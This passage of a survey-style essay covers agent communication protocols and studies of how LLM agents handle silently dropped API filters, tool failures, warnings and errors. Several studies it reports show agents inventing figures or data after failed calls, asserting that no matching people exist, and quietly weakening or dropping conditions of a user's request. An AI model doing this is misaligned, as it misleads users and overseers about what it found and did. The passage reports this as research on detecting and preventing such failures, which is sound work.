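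The document states the units, which an English sentence might leave out. But the agents left out fog, and they wrote no rule for unknown fields or values. If the weather service started returning "foggy", the tour agent's code, like any other receiver, would have to ignore it, refuse it or pass it to the model. If the weather agent followed Agora's rules, it would first write a new document with a new hash, so the tour agent would at least learn that the format had changed.

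#### What it cost

Negotiating the weather format and writing the code cost 4.3 cents in model fees. An exchange in ordinary language cost 2 cents on average, so the format paid for itself by the third use.

In a larger test, 85 assistant agents sent 1,000 requests to 15 services that offered things like hotel rooms, taxis and food. The requests cost $36.23 when the agents used only ordinary language and $7.67 with Agora. An assistant looked for an existing document after three similar requests to the same service, and started a negotiation after five. Negotiation made up only 6% of Agora's cost, while messages in ordinary language made up 54%, checking whether existing documents suited the task 22%, and writing code 17%.

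These results show that negotiated formats are cheap when requests repeat, even with models from 2024, but not that the agents understood each other. Marro and colleagues report that 8 of the 1,000 requests failed because a Google service didn't respond, but they didn't measure how often the other replies were right. Some tools also only imitated real actions, such as sending a taxi, so a misunderstanding could have had no consequences.

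### The Agent Network Protocol's test stage

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is a set of open protocols that lets agents find, identify and talk to each other across the internet. One part, the meta-protocol layer, builds on the same idea as Agora. Chang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper*, describe how it works:

1. One agent describes in ordinary language what it needs, what it will send and what it expects back. It also proposes one or more protocols.
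2. The other agent's model accepts a proposal, makes a different one, or refuses because it can't do the job. This continues until they agree or give up.
3. Each agent generates code for the agreed protocol and installs it.
4. The agents agree on test data and try out the code together.
5. They begin real communication, using the code they have tested.

If their needs change, they start again.

Joint testing is the most useful addition, because it checks behaviour as well as wording. The buyer could propose a test order for ten cartridges at $26 each with a limit of $200. If the seller's code applied the limit to each cartridge, it would accept the $260 order, and the buyer would discover the mistake before spending any money. The buyer has to choose the right test, though, because an order at $18 a cartridge would be accepted under either reading.

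Chang and colleagues acknowledge that negotiating before every exchange would be slow and very expensive. They want agents to save and share the results, but leave open how to reward sharing and how everyone would settle on one of several competing formats. The white paper gives no measurements of cost or accuracy. For high-risk actions such as transferring money, ANP also requires a person's explicit approval, which gives that person a chance to notice that $260 is too much.

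ANP also still uses shared vocabularies. According to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), it labels information with terms compatible with Schema.org, so the agents have some common definitions before they start to negotiate.

Few designers have followed this approach. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) found that most protocols either fix a single interface or have developers define several in advance. It identified only two, Agora and ANP, that let agents develop new formats while running.

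### NLIP: asking in plain language

Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025), a formal standard adopted that December, goes further and makes ordinary language the main way to communicate. Each message states its format, a more specific subformat (such as the language of a text) and the content. Every implementation must accept English text. If an agent receives program code in a language it doesn't support, it should explain this in a text reply, much like `not-understood`.

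Two programs that use NLIP don't need the same internal data structure. One might store an address as a host and a port, and the other as a single URL. The first sends "I am running on port 8000 locally", and the second program's model turns the sentence into a URL. In principle, a developer can then add a field to one program without changing the other.

Ecma International's presentation *Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (2026) gives an example of an unknown field. A registry keeps a record of each agent, including whether its operations are idempotent, meaning that repeating one has no further effect. Agent A has no such field and registers with only its name and address. The registry asks whether A's operations are idempotent, and A replies that it can't interpret the message. The registry then records "false" and reports back that A does not support idempotency, and A confirms this.

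A's last answer is poor evidence, because A had just failed to interpret a question about the same thing. The example works mainly because "false" is the safe value. Other agents will avoid repeating A's operations, which does little harm if repeating them would have been safe. With a spending limit, the seller has no similarly safe option except to decline every order.

A second example in the presentation is more convincing. Agent B says it is idempotent, but the registry's model misreads this and records "false". When the registry repeats the record back, B corrects it. A seller could confirm the toner order the same way by replying, "Ten cartridges for $260 in total, with a limit of $200 per cartridge?" The buyer could then correct the limit before the seller took the order.

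This confirmation requires an extra exchange. At Agora's average cost of 2 cents, the exchange would be worth paying for if it prevented a $60 overspend on more than about one order in 3,000. This calculation leaves out the delay, which may matter more than the fee.

Ecma's examples are illustrations rather than tests, and the presentation has no figures on how often such exchanges succeed. Developers can already try the protocol, though. *NLIP Agent*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit AG2, explains how to make an agent available over NLIP and how to connect to a remote one.

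### How learned receivers differ from ordinary software

A developer can list every method that an ordinary program supports, but nobody can list everything a language model can do. The model may handle a request that its developer never considered and fail at a similar one. An agent's abilities also change when its developer switches to a new model, even if its Agent Card stays the same.

Agent Cards describe skills in prose. A sample card in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that can compute descriptive statistics, run hypothesis tests and fit regression models to tabular data. A client that needs a sales forecast has to judge whether that description covers it, and two clients could reasonably disagree. A client looking for `tasks/search`, by contrast, only has to check whether the name is on the list.

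The cards also leave out how well an agent performs. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) points out that A2A and MCP descriptions have no field for how often a skill succeeds, whether accuracy falls with longer inputs, or when the claim needs checking again. A reliable agent and one that exaggerates can publish identical descriptions.

#### Declared skills and actual skills

Evidence on how well descriptions match abilities is still thin, but it suggests that mismatches are common. *SkillConsist* (2026) examines Agent Skills, which are packages that give an agent a reusable workflow. It looks for skills that lack a described function, have an undescribed one, or contradict their description. Human reviewers checked 633 skills, and the resulting data contains 442 inconsistencies. One skill can have several, so at most 70% of the skills were affected, and perhaps far fewer.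 These inconsistencies can lead an agent to choose the wrong skill or trigger undescribed behaviour.

*SW-A²-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can turn existing software into working agents, and describes several failures. One agent had such a broad description that it overshadowed a more specialised one. Two chemistry agents were both labelled "Generic software agent", so other agents couldn't tell them apart from their cards. An image tool rejected every valid request because its code was written for a different type of data from the one it received, so an agent could read the tool's description correctly and still end up with a tool that didn't work. These agents were generated automatically for a benchmark, so the failures don't show how often cards that people write are wrong.

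#### Different readings and fluent replies

A model may also interpret the same element differently on two occasions. Suppose a seller's model correctly applies the limit to the whole order 95% of the time. A developer who tried ten orders would have about a 60% chance of seeing no mistakes (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), but the model would misapply the limit on about 50 of every 1,000 real orders. Ordinary code that applied the limit incorrectly would usually do so on every similar order, so one good test would find the mistake.

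A fluent reply doesn't prove that the model understood. A seller that mistakenly applies the limit to each cartridge could just as naturally reply, "I will respect your spending limit." Asking the seller to restate the limit helps, but asking for a decision is better, such as whether it would accept ten cartridges at $26. Even a correct answer shows only how the model read the limit this time. Experiments can separately test whether agents notice mistakes that the other side doesn't report.

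### Interpreting once and running code afterwards

Supporters of this view have a good reply to the worry about inconsistent readings, which is that a model can do the interpreting during setup and write code to handle later messages. Agora and ANP both work this way. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) makes a similar case for translating between existing services, where a model can match the fields in two formats and write an adapter that others can reuse.

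*SAGAI-MID* (2026) compares the two approaches in software that sits between programs with different data formats. A model either translates each message directly or writes translation code that the software reuses. Across ten scenarios, models were correct on the first attempt 73% to 90% of the time. Writing code was more accurate than translating directly, and after the first use it gave consistent results at a lower cost per message. *SAGAI-MID* therefore recommends code for regular use and direct translation for one-off jobs or formats that change often.

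A first attempt that fails at least one time in ten isn't good enough for unsupervised purchases, although newer models may well do better, and developers can test code before using it. If the model's translation fails in *SAGAI-MID*, the software tries a vote among several outputs and then fixed rules, so that every request gets a response. That is helpful for a temperature reading, but if the software can't translate an order with a spending limit, an error would be safer than the best remaining guess.

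Fixed code can also keep repeating an early misunderstanding. If the seller's model misreads the limit as $200 per cartridge during setup, its code will apply that limit to every order until somebody notices. But everyone can inspect the code and repeat the test that exposes the mistake, which is much harder with a model that misreads one order in twenty.

A new element can also arrive after setup. Suppose the agreed format has fields for the item and quantity, and a buyer adds `maxTotal`. Under Agora, agents can return to ordinary language when their code fails unexpectedly. But code that skips unknown fields doesn't fail, so it fills the order for $260 without involving the model. The seller's code therefore has to stop at unknown fields like `maxTotal` and pass the order to the model, which can ask the buyer what the field means.

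## Do AI agents notice when part of a request was ignored?

A receiver can safely ignore an unknown element if the sender doesn't need to know it was ignored, or can find out. For example, a buyer needs to know if a seller ignored the buyer's spending limit, and the reply is usually its only evidence.

FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, requires search replies to include a link that repeats the search as the server carried it out. If a clinic searches for patients over 60 with diabetes and the server can't filter by age, the link contains only the diabetes condition. HL7, the organisation behind FHIR, recommends that servers ignore search parameters they don't recognise, partly because the client can see which ones the server used. HL7 requires client software to check the link where necessary. The software might then apply a missing filter itself or warn the user.

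Most services that agents call have no such link. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without one, using commercial APIs (services that other programs call over the web) and twelve language models.

### Four searches for vice presidents

One of these APIs finds people by job level and company size. Li and colleagues sent it four searches, and each returned HTTP status 200 (success) with no error message.

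| Job level | Number of employees | Results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | not given | 160,884 |

Only the first search is correct. In the second, the API didn't recognise `vice_president` and returned nobody, as if companies of that size had no vice presidents. The third used a hyphen instead of the comma the API requires in a range, so the API discarded the size filter. It returned the same number of results as the fourth search, which had no size filter. Li and colleagues call this a silent drop.

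Silently ignoring part of a request is probably more dangerous than returning no results. A careful agent might question an empty result, but 160,884 records look like a good answer, even though about 132,000 of them don't match the requested company size. A seller that ignores a spending limit causes the same kind of failure.

### How to detect a discarded filter

An agent normally makes only one of these calls, and a single reply doesn't show whether a filter had any effect. Li and colleagues therefore make three calls for each parameter they test:

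1. a base call that leaves the parameter out
2. the same call with a valid value for the parameter
3. the same call with an altered value, such as a synonym, a different separator or another spelling

They record the number of results and the identity of the first five. In the example, the base call finds 160,884 people, the valid value `51,200` finds 28,417, and the altered value `51-200` finds 160,884 again. The lower count for the valid value shows that the filter can change the results. Since the altered value changed nothing, the server must have discarded it.

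| Reply to the altered value | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| An error | Honest error |
| Same results as the valid value | The server interpreted it correctly |
| No results, although the valid value found some | Silent empty result |
| Same results as the base call | Silent drop |
| Some other set of results | The server read it as a different value |

If the valid value gives the same results as the base call, the method cannot distinguish a discarded filter from a working one. Li and colleagues excluded 42 of 135 parameters for this reason. The server may always ignore some of those parameters, so the method probably undercounts silent drops. The data can also change between calls. One search found 3,216,043 results and, two calls later, 3,216,042, so the researchers made each base call twice and allowed for small differences.

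An agent could run the same test before relying on an unfamiliar search filter. To test a spending limit this way, the buyer would have to request quotes rather than place real orders.

### Which parameters fail silently

An API's published schema can specify a parameter's legal values in a form that software can check, such as a list, a pattern or a numeric range. It can also describe them only in prose, which takes a person or a language model to interpret.

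Li and colleagues examined 2,501 public API descriptions with 721,320 parameters. Only 15.2% of the parameters had any constraint that software could check, and 7.5% had a list of legal values. The lack of a constraint isn't always a design flaw, since a surname field, for example, needs no list of legal values. More worryingly, 40.1% of the descriptions stated at least one rule in prose that was missing from the schema.

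The researchers then sent altered values to APIs from 27 companies through Monid, a platform that offers many companies' APIs through one interface. They excluded cases where the server interpreted the altered value correctly. When the schema had a checkable constraint, the caller received an explicit error in all 111 cases. When the rule was stated only in prose, the call failed silently in 44 of 61 cases.

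Monid checks every request against the published schema before passing it on. This check produced 110 of the 111 honest errors, so those requests never reached the companies' servers. The check can reject only what the schema rules out, so requests that broke a prose rule passed it and reached the companies, where most of them failed silently.

This still supports the strict view, because a checking layer can reject bad values that a lenient server would accept, as long as the schema contains the rule. Monid's rejections were also more useful, because every one named the parameter and listed its legal values, while the companies' own rejections contained only the words "Invalid input: HTTP 400".

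### How the models handled unlisted values

Li and colleagues gave twelve models from eight families ordinary tasks, such as finding people who work in human resources at US companies. The people-search API accepts `hr` as a department but returns nothing for `human_resources`. The description of the department field gives only one of the eighteen accepted terms, "executive", as an example.

The models failed on all 88 attempts that depended on this field. They failed on only 9 of 178 attempts that depended on two other fields of the same API, whose descriptions listed the accepted values. When the researchers added a list of accepted departments to the schema, the models failed on none of 89 attempts that depended on the first field.

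The figure of 88 out of 88 comes from a single field, so it is not an estimate of how often agents fail in general. The researchers repeated the experiment with two more companies and got no silent empty results. One API required language codes such as `en`, which every model already knew. Models have trouble when the accepted terms are neither published nor easy to guess, and this could easily be true of extensions that companies write for themselves.

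The zero also overstates how much the list helps, because a search can return the wrong people. The accepted departments that the researchers recovered include `it` and `product`, but searching for `engineering` returns nothing. A model looking for engineers will have to choose a related department from the list instead.

#### What the user heard

In another experiment, the models could read the API's reply and call the API again before answering the user. In 94 of 192 runs, the choice of words caused the final result to be empty.

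The agent tried a different value before answering in only 11 of the 94 cases (12%), and none of those attempts worked. One agent looking for information security staff tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the API lists these people under `it`. Another removed the filter and received 42,619,384 records, as it would have if the API had silently dropped the filter.

A separate model then classified the answers. In 41% of the runs the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 28% it did so without caution. One answer was "There are no people who work in human resources at US companies." In 12% of the runs the agent invented a figure, such as 120,000 human resources workers. The models didn't deny that people existed when the search returned real records, so the empty results seem to have caused the false answers.

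The 12% detection rate is a strict measure because it counts only agents that tried again. Most answers contained some caution, and one agent pointed out that the department value might need to be different but left it to the user. This is acceptable for a search, but a buying agent that suspected its limit had no effect and let the order stand would still have spent $260.

### When the agent weakens its own request

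One of the additional companies runs a car search. It describes the condition field as "used or new", although the API also accepts `cpo`, for certified pre-owned cars (used cars with an inspection and usually a warranty). When users asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent `used` in all 23 attempts. The API returned 21 used cars, and nothing in the reply suggested a problem.

Li and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade. The agent replaces what the user wanted with the closest thing the documentation lets it express. The server does what the request specifies, so the three-call test finds nothing wrong, and only someone who knows what the user asked for can notice the substitution.

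Adding `cpo` to a list in the schema ended the downgrades. With an incomplete list, they would presumably have continued, because a validator would accept `used` and reject the correct term.

Negotiation carries the same risk. Suppose a seller declares that it supports a price limit per item but not per order. A buying agent with $200 for the whole order might enter 200 in the per-item field. The seller would then correctly accept an order for ten cartridges at $26 each, and the total would be $260 even though neither side had ignored anything.

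### Unknown fields and extensions

Most of this evidence concerns unknown values in known fields. A spending-limit extension is more like an unknown field, which Li and colleagues cover only in a footnote. They sent an undeclared parameter to five API endpoints through Monid. One endpoint rejected it as unrecognised, and the other four ignored it and returned normal results.

Five is a very small sample, but a larger one had a similar result. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) found that 10 of 15 public research APIs ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count. Silently ignoring part of a request therefore seems common among existing web services, whatever agent protocols prescribe. An MCP server that wraps such a service will pass this behaviour on to agents unless it adds its own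 checks.

Li and colleagues tested only calls that read data and cost at most two cents. Companies may check purchases more carefully than searches, so the figure of 44 out of 61 can't be assumed to apply to purchases. The study also used the APIs available on one platform rather than a random sample.

The authors are also affiliated with the organisation that runs Monid, which they disclose. They argue that the results make the vendors behind the platform look bad rather than the platform look good. This is only partly convincing, because evidence that a checking layer catches errors vendors miss helps a company that sells one market its product. But they released their data with an identifier for every call, so others can check individual results, and the survey of public API descriptions does not depend on Monid.

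### Failures with and without an error message

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) broke tools on purpose to compare silent failures with announced ones. Six models worked on simulated tasks such as booking travel and managing files, in some runs without a deliberate fault and in others with one faulty tool call. In the faulty runs, the agent received either an explicit error (a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter) or a normal-looking reply with a wrong value, such as a number that was 20% to 60% off. Another model then read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the reply as a problem.

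| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
| --- | --- |
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The last row shows that agents often report problems when nothing is wrong, so some of the 58.8% may be luck rather than detection. Agents noticed 91.2% of the time when the tool rejected a renamed parameter with an error, which is the case closest to a strict receiver.

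Kraishan did not test a lenient tool that ignores the renamed parameter. A tool that returns a wrong value is an imperfect substitute, because the error may be easier to catch. If a car's fuel tank holds 50 litres and the tool reports 60, the agent can see the contradiction. When a search ignores one of its filters, the results may contain no such contradiction.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, come closer to that case. They made the same tool call fail in three ways, varying only the content of the reply. When the reply contained misleading partial data, agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 35.2% of runs. This fell to 19.8% with an empty reply and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable. In one run, an agent received only half the rows of a sales table, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

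Kaynar and colleagues call the cause silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts the faulty data when it first receives it and bases its answer on it. In 91% of runs where the reply contained partial or corrupted data, the agent repeated the call at most once. Empty replies did less harm than partial ones, which fits the suspicion that silently ignoring part of a request is more dangerous than returning nothing.

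The problem also appears over MCP. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) placed a program between agents and their MCP tools and altered one reply at a time. Five agent set-ups passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of 10 tests when the tool returned an error, timed out or replied with the wrong fields, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when the data was out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. The worst score was for silently empty replies.

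#### Telling agents to check

Instructing agents to look for such failures has had mixed results. Kraishan added a line asking two of the models to check every result, but they did not get better at detecting wrong values. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never invent a value. This helped after explicit errors, but the fabrication rate on truncated data went from 38% to 40%.

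A different instruction worked much better in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026). Before answering, the model had to write "OK" or "FAILED", depending on whether a tool it was forced to call had returned a usable value. The tool never did. The instruction cut dishonest answers, meaning made-up values or false excuses, from 14.1% to 0.9% across all types of failure. Without it, the model never answered dishonestly when the tool reported an error, but it did so in 45.3% of cases when the tool reported success and gave "REDACTED" in place of the value.

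These results probably differ because of what the replies contained. A model can tell from the reply alone that "REDACTED" is not an account balance, and the instruction makes it check. Half a table of sales may look complete, so checking more carefully doesn't help much.

More capable models also have this problem, at least so far. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even with a prompt that warned of tool failures, the models' recovery rate was on average 37 percentage points lower after a plausible wrong reply than after an explicit error. Among the open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points on ordinary tasks but only 5 points on recovery.

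Newer models may well do better, but they can only notice a problem if the reply contains evidence of it. If the seller's reply gives the total as $260, the buying agent can compare it with its $200 limit, and so can one line of code in its harness. If the reply is just "Order accepted", even a better model can't tell from that whether the total is within the limit.

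## Do warnings and refusals change what agents do next?

The Aries warning about ignored fields and the strict seller's error both rely on the buying agent to act on the message. Experiments from 2026 suggest that agents often carry on after a warning without changing what they do. Errors work better, but mostly when they include a next step the agent can take.

### SilentGuard's survey of research APIs

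Dip and colleagues ran the most direct test of warnings. They built SilentGuard, a set of checks that a harness runs on every tool result. They first ran the survey in which 10 of 15 public research APIs ignored a misnamed filter, sending each API an unfiltered query, a correctly filtered one, and two or three with a plausible but wrong filter name. The worst result came from ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, which reported 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number.

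Three APIs also ignored a filter whose value contained a typo, and six of the 14 that the researchers could test returned fewer records per page than requested, all without returning an error. In total, 11 of the 15 APIs failed silently on at least one kind of mistake. The five that didn't ignore misnamed filters rejected them with an error, so strict checking is practical for a public service.

### The count check

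A wrong count usually looks as plausible as a right one, so SilentGuard sends extra queries to test it. Suppose a catalogue has 400 records, of which 120 meet condition A. Of those 120, 30 also meet condition B and the other 90 don't. On any API that applies its filters correctly,

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

where N is the number of records the API reports. If the API ignores B, it returns 120 for all three queries, and the two sides no longer match:

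| Query | Filters work | API ignores B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 30 | 120 |
| A and not B | 90 | 120 |
| Sum of the two | 120 | 240 |
| A alone | 120 | 120 |

The harness repeats the test for each condition in the request, which takes two extra queries per condition. The test doesn't use a language model or require anyone to know the right answer in advance.

The check can show that an API's answers contradict each other, but not that they are correct. If a search for batch 1 also matches batches 10 to 19, the API might count 45 records inside the batch and 75 outside it. These still add up to 120, so the wrong count passes the check.

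### Warning the agent or withholding the result

Dip and colleagues gave agents 36 tasks that each asked how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The catalogue returned only a number, and in the faulty runs it made the same mistake every time the agent asked. The researchers tested six kinds of fault on seven open models, then on three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The table shows how often the agent reported a wrong count in the faulty runs.

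| Model | No check | Warning | Warning, and the agent may say it cannot tell | Harness withholds the count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven open models (average) | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

The warning named the condition that had failed the check, much as an Aries warning names the fields a recipient ignored. It made almost no difference on the open models, even though the agents noticed it. In runs with an earlier version of the warning, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the problem.

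The grading makes warnings look slightly worse than they are because it counted answers like "120, although this result failed a check" as wrong, even though the warning would give a person reason to doubt the number. The warning would be lost if a program copied only the 120 into an order.

The agents seem to have assumed that they had to give a number. A short instruction allowing them to say the count could not be determined cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%. Without the check's evidence, the same instruction left 73.3% of answers wrong, so it didn't simply make the agents more cautious. The effect varied widely between the open models, with wrong answers ranging from 0% to 59%, so it is hard for a developer to rely on.

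SilentGuard leaves less to the model. If a count fails the check twice, the harness removes it from the reply and tells the agent not to guess. It then accepts a count only from a query that has passed the check. After two other answers are rejected, the harness itself reports that the count cannot be determined.

Removing the number mattered. When the harness applied the same rule for accepting answers but left the failed count visible, 8.8% of the open models' answers and 33.9% of GPT-5.6's were wrong. In about half of the open models' wrong answers, the agent had kept changing its query until one passed the check, then reported that query's count even though the query answered a different question.

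The three GPT-5.6 versions averaged 70.2% wrong answers without a check and 0.5% with SilentGuard. Sol gave the most wrong answers without a check but responded best to the warning, so a model's tendency to trust its tools does not reliably predict how it will respond to a warning. On tasks with no fault, the warning lowered the three models' average accuracy from 92.1% to 71.8%, a drop the researchers do not explain. With SilentGuard, accuracy on these tasks was 98.1%.

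#### Abstaining is not recovering

When SilentGuard prevents a wrong answer, the agent almost always gives no answer rather than a correct one. In the faulty runs, 95.8% of the open models' responses with SilentGuard contained no count, and the share of correct answers was 2.4%, down from 16.4% without a check. Agents without a check were sometimes right because one of the faults often left the requested count intact. On fault-free tasks, accuracy was 84.9% with or without SilentGuard.

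On these faults, withholding is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. Purchases easily meet that condition, and most research probably does too. If a quarter of calls were faulty, agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while unguarded agents would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those wrong.

The protection also depends on the check detecting the fault. The researchers later wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. The share of wrong counts fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and all the remaining wrong counts came from faults that kept the sums consistent.

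The researchers also tried a harness that repaired a failed count by calculating it another way. It gave the right answer in 57.3% of the original faulty runs, far more than SilentGuard did, but on the new faults it released 49 wrong counts marked as verified. A seller creates the same problem when it guesses what a limit means and then confirms that it complied.

### Warnings that offer a way forward

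In the counting tasks, the agents could not reliably get the right number, so giving up was usually a good response to a warning. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, tested warnings when agents had another way to do the task. Their program learns rules, such as "this price is always positive", from successful calls. When a result breaks a rule, the program keeps the result and adds a notice that names the broken rule and lists other tools the agent could use.

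On 80 multi-step workflows with silent faults, four models completed 90 of 320 runs with the notice and 35 without it. After a notice, the agent switched to a listed tool about half the time. When the researchers removed only the list of tools from the notice, agents did no better than without a notice. Adding more detail about the fault made no detectable difference, although the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

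Notices helped most when the fault would otherwise have stopped the task. In simulated retail work, notices about an impossible order status raised one model's completions from 6 to 20 out of 50. Notices about totals that didn't add up left completions at 35 out of 50, because most of those tasks succeeded anyway. False alarms can also do harm. In workflows without a fault, they coincided with five runs changing from failure to success and five changing from success to failure.

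These results are compatible with SilentGuard's. Permission to say "I can't tell" and a list of other tools both give the agent a next step, while an agent given only a warning still has to finish the task with a doubtful number. A seller's warning that it ignored the spending limit would probably be more useful with instructions and a deadline for cancelling the order.

### Refusing undocumented parameters

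SilentGuard also has a strict check for APIs that publish a list of their parameters. The harness rejects any request with an unlisted parameter and shows the agent the allowed names. Dip and colleagues tested this on nine real APIs, using documentation in which they had renamed one filter.

The open models gave a wrong count 89.8% of the time without a check and 21.3% with SilentGuard. Rejecting undocumented parameters lowered the rate about as much on its own, to 21.0%. Here the agents did recover, with correct answers rising from 3.5% to 69.5% with SilentGuard. GPT-5.6's rate of wrong counts fell from 57.8% to 8.9%.

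The error was most useful when its list of allowed parameters included the correct filter name. This was the case for five of the APIs, where SilentGuard left at most 6% of answers wrong. The other four put their filters inside a search string, such as `human[orgn]`, so the agent had to work out the syntax itself, and between 29% and 57% of answers were still wrong.

Some agents responded by dropping part of their query. The researchers replayed 60 wrong final queries from SilentGuard runs on APIs that take a search string. In 14 of them the agent had dropped the second condition, and in 38 it had written a different query, for example by using plain words instead of a field. Dropping the condition is much like a buying agent resending a refused order without its spending limit.

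The strict check also misses errors where a valid parameter has an invalid value. When the altered documentation gave the wrong date format for a valid filter, every answer was wrong with this check alone. Adding a test that changes the filter's value and looks for a change in the count cut wrong answers to 20.0%, but almost all the other answers were "unknown" and only 2.9% were correct.

### Repairing calls after an interface changes

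In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) examined whether errors help agents keep up when a tool's interface changes but its function stays the same. They changed the interfaces by adding outdated examples to tool descriptions, renaming parameters, and adding similar tools that the agent didn't need.

A validator then checked each call for the tool's name, the required fields and the structure of the arguments. If the call was invalid, the model received a list of the errors, its own call and a compact description of the tool, and had one attempt to repair the call. If the call didn't name a tool, the model first had to choose one from those available.

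The main tests used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 300 conversation-based tasks and 200 single requests. Repair raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on the conversations and from 58.0% to 80.5% on the single requests. Among tasks the model had solved before the interface changed, repair fixed 19 of 22 failures on the conversations and 33 of 45 on the single requests, and broke no call that was already correct.

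A second attempt was not enough by itself. In separate runs, the researchers compared repair with two simpler responses:

| What the model received | Conversations | Single requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (first attempt) | 71.3% | 59.0% |
| The same prompt again | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| A notice that the call was invalid, with the names of the available tools | 75.3% | 62.5% |
| The specific errors, its own call and the tool's description | 81.3% | 79.5% |

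Renaming parameters lowered scores only slightly. On the conversations, renaming alone lowered them by 0.7 percentage points, while adding one similar tool lowered them by 4.7. The model could read the new names in the current schema, which is easier than working from outdated information. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the model can choose the right tool and fill in its fields, rather than how it handles unknown fields.

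The benefit varied by model. A larger Qwen model improved from 63.5% to 84.5% on the single requests, but Llama-4-Scout recovered only 1 of 11 failures because it often failed to name any tool, so the validator had nothing to check against. GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.5 points to the changes and regained 2.0 of them, a gain too small to separate from chance. More capable models may therefore need this kind of repair less. The researchers designed the changes themselves, although six of the 11 real changelog entries they examined from Notion and Stripe closely matched their categories.

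Kraishan also measured recovery after a tool rejected a renamed parameter. Agents reached the expected final state in 59.2% of runs, close to the 63.3% agreement between two runs without a fault, and needed 1.85 extra steps on average. But the tool rejected the call only once, so an agent that resent it unchanged would have succeeded too.

### What an error should contain

In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) varied the contents of an error while keeping everything else nearly the same. Two small models each played 50 text-based games in which they had to find and use objects. A validator rejected any plan that contained an impossible command, such as opening a chest that was already open. Each model had four attempts per game.

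| Contents of the error | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The number of the command that failed | 14 | 8 |
| The location and the rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| Both of these and a list of valid commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| Both of these and a list of valid commands, in named fields | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the list of valid commands. In a smaller set of games, allowing eight attempts instead of four didn't help the models that received only the basic error. These games needed just two steps, so a list of up to 12 commands may have revealed much of the solution. Few real requests have such a short list of valid replacements, but a rejected field name often does.

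Naming the specific fault also helps when agents maintain written instructions. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) had models update skills that outside changes had made obsolete. Models succeeded on a single attempt in 78% of cases when they were told which assumption no longer held, and in 10% when they were told only that the skill was out of date. The gap is partly due to the test itself, because many updates required a particular new value and the more detailed message often supplied it.

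Errors from MCP servers don't usually contain this much, at least in fields that software can read. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, caused 21 failures on ten servers. In 18 cases, dedicated fields showed that the call had failed, and in eight they pointed to a broad type of response. They never identified a specific cause, a repair the client could carry out, or whether the call was safe to repeat. The accompanying text often contained more. A language model can use that text (Ray and Goyal's prose errors worked as well as structured ones), but an ordinary harness can't reliably interpret it.

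#### Where the agent sees the error

The same error message can also have different effects depending on where it appears. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that five of six open models usually failed to retry a call after a temporary error when the error appeared in the tool's reply, where agents normally see it. When the researchers moved the error into a separate note, the same five almost always responded correctly.

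The way the harness delivered a note about an error affected whether Llama-3.1-8B stopped calling a tool when no retry could fix the problem. When the harness deleted the failed call and attached the note to the original request, the model never stopped in 60 cases, even when the note told it not to call any tool again. It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the note arrived as a new message after the failed call.

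In a small test, a data service refused a coding agent access. The agent invented the data and wrote a results file anyway in two of six runs with one model and three of six with another. When the harness added a note saying that retrying wouldn't help and that the agent should tell the user, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and never invented data. As in the SilentGuard experiments, the agent behaved better once it had explicit permission to stop.

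For temporary errors, the note's instruction was to repeat the call. Woo and colleagues warn against repeating payments and other actions with lasting effects. If an order for ten cartridges times out, the seller may already have accepted it, and a second attempt could buy ten more.

### Using the harness to enforce a limit

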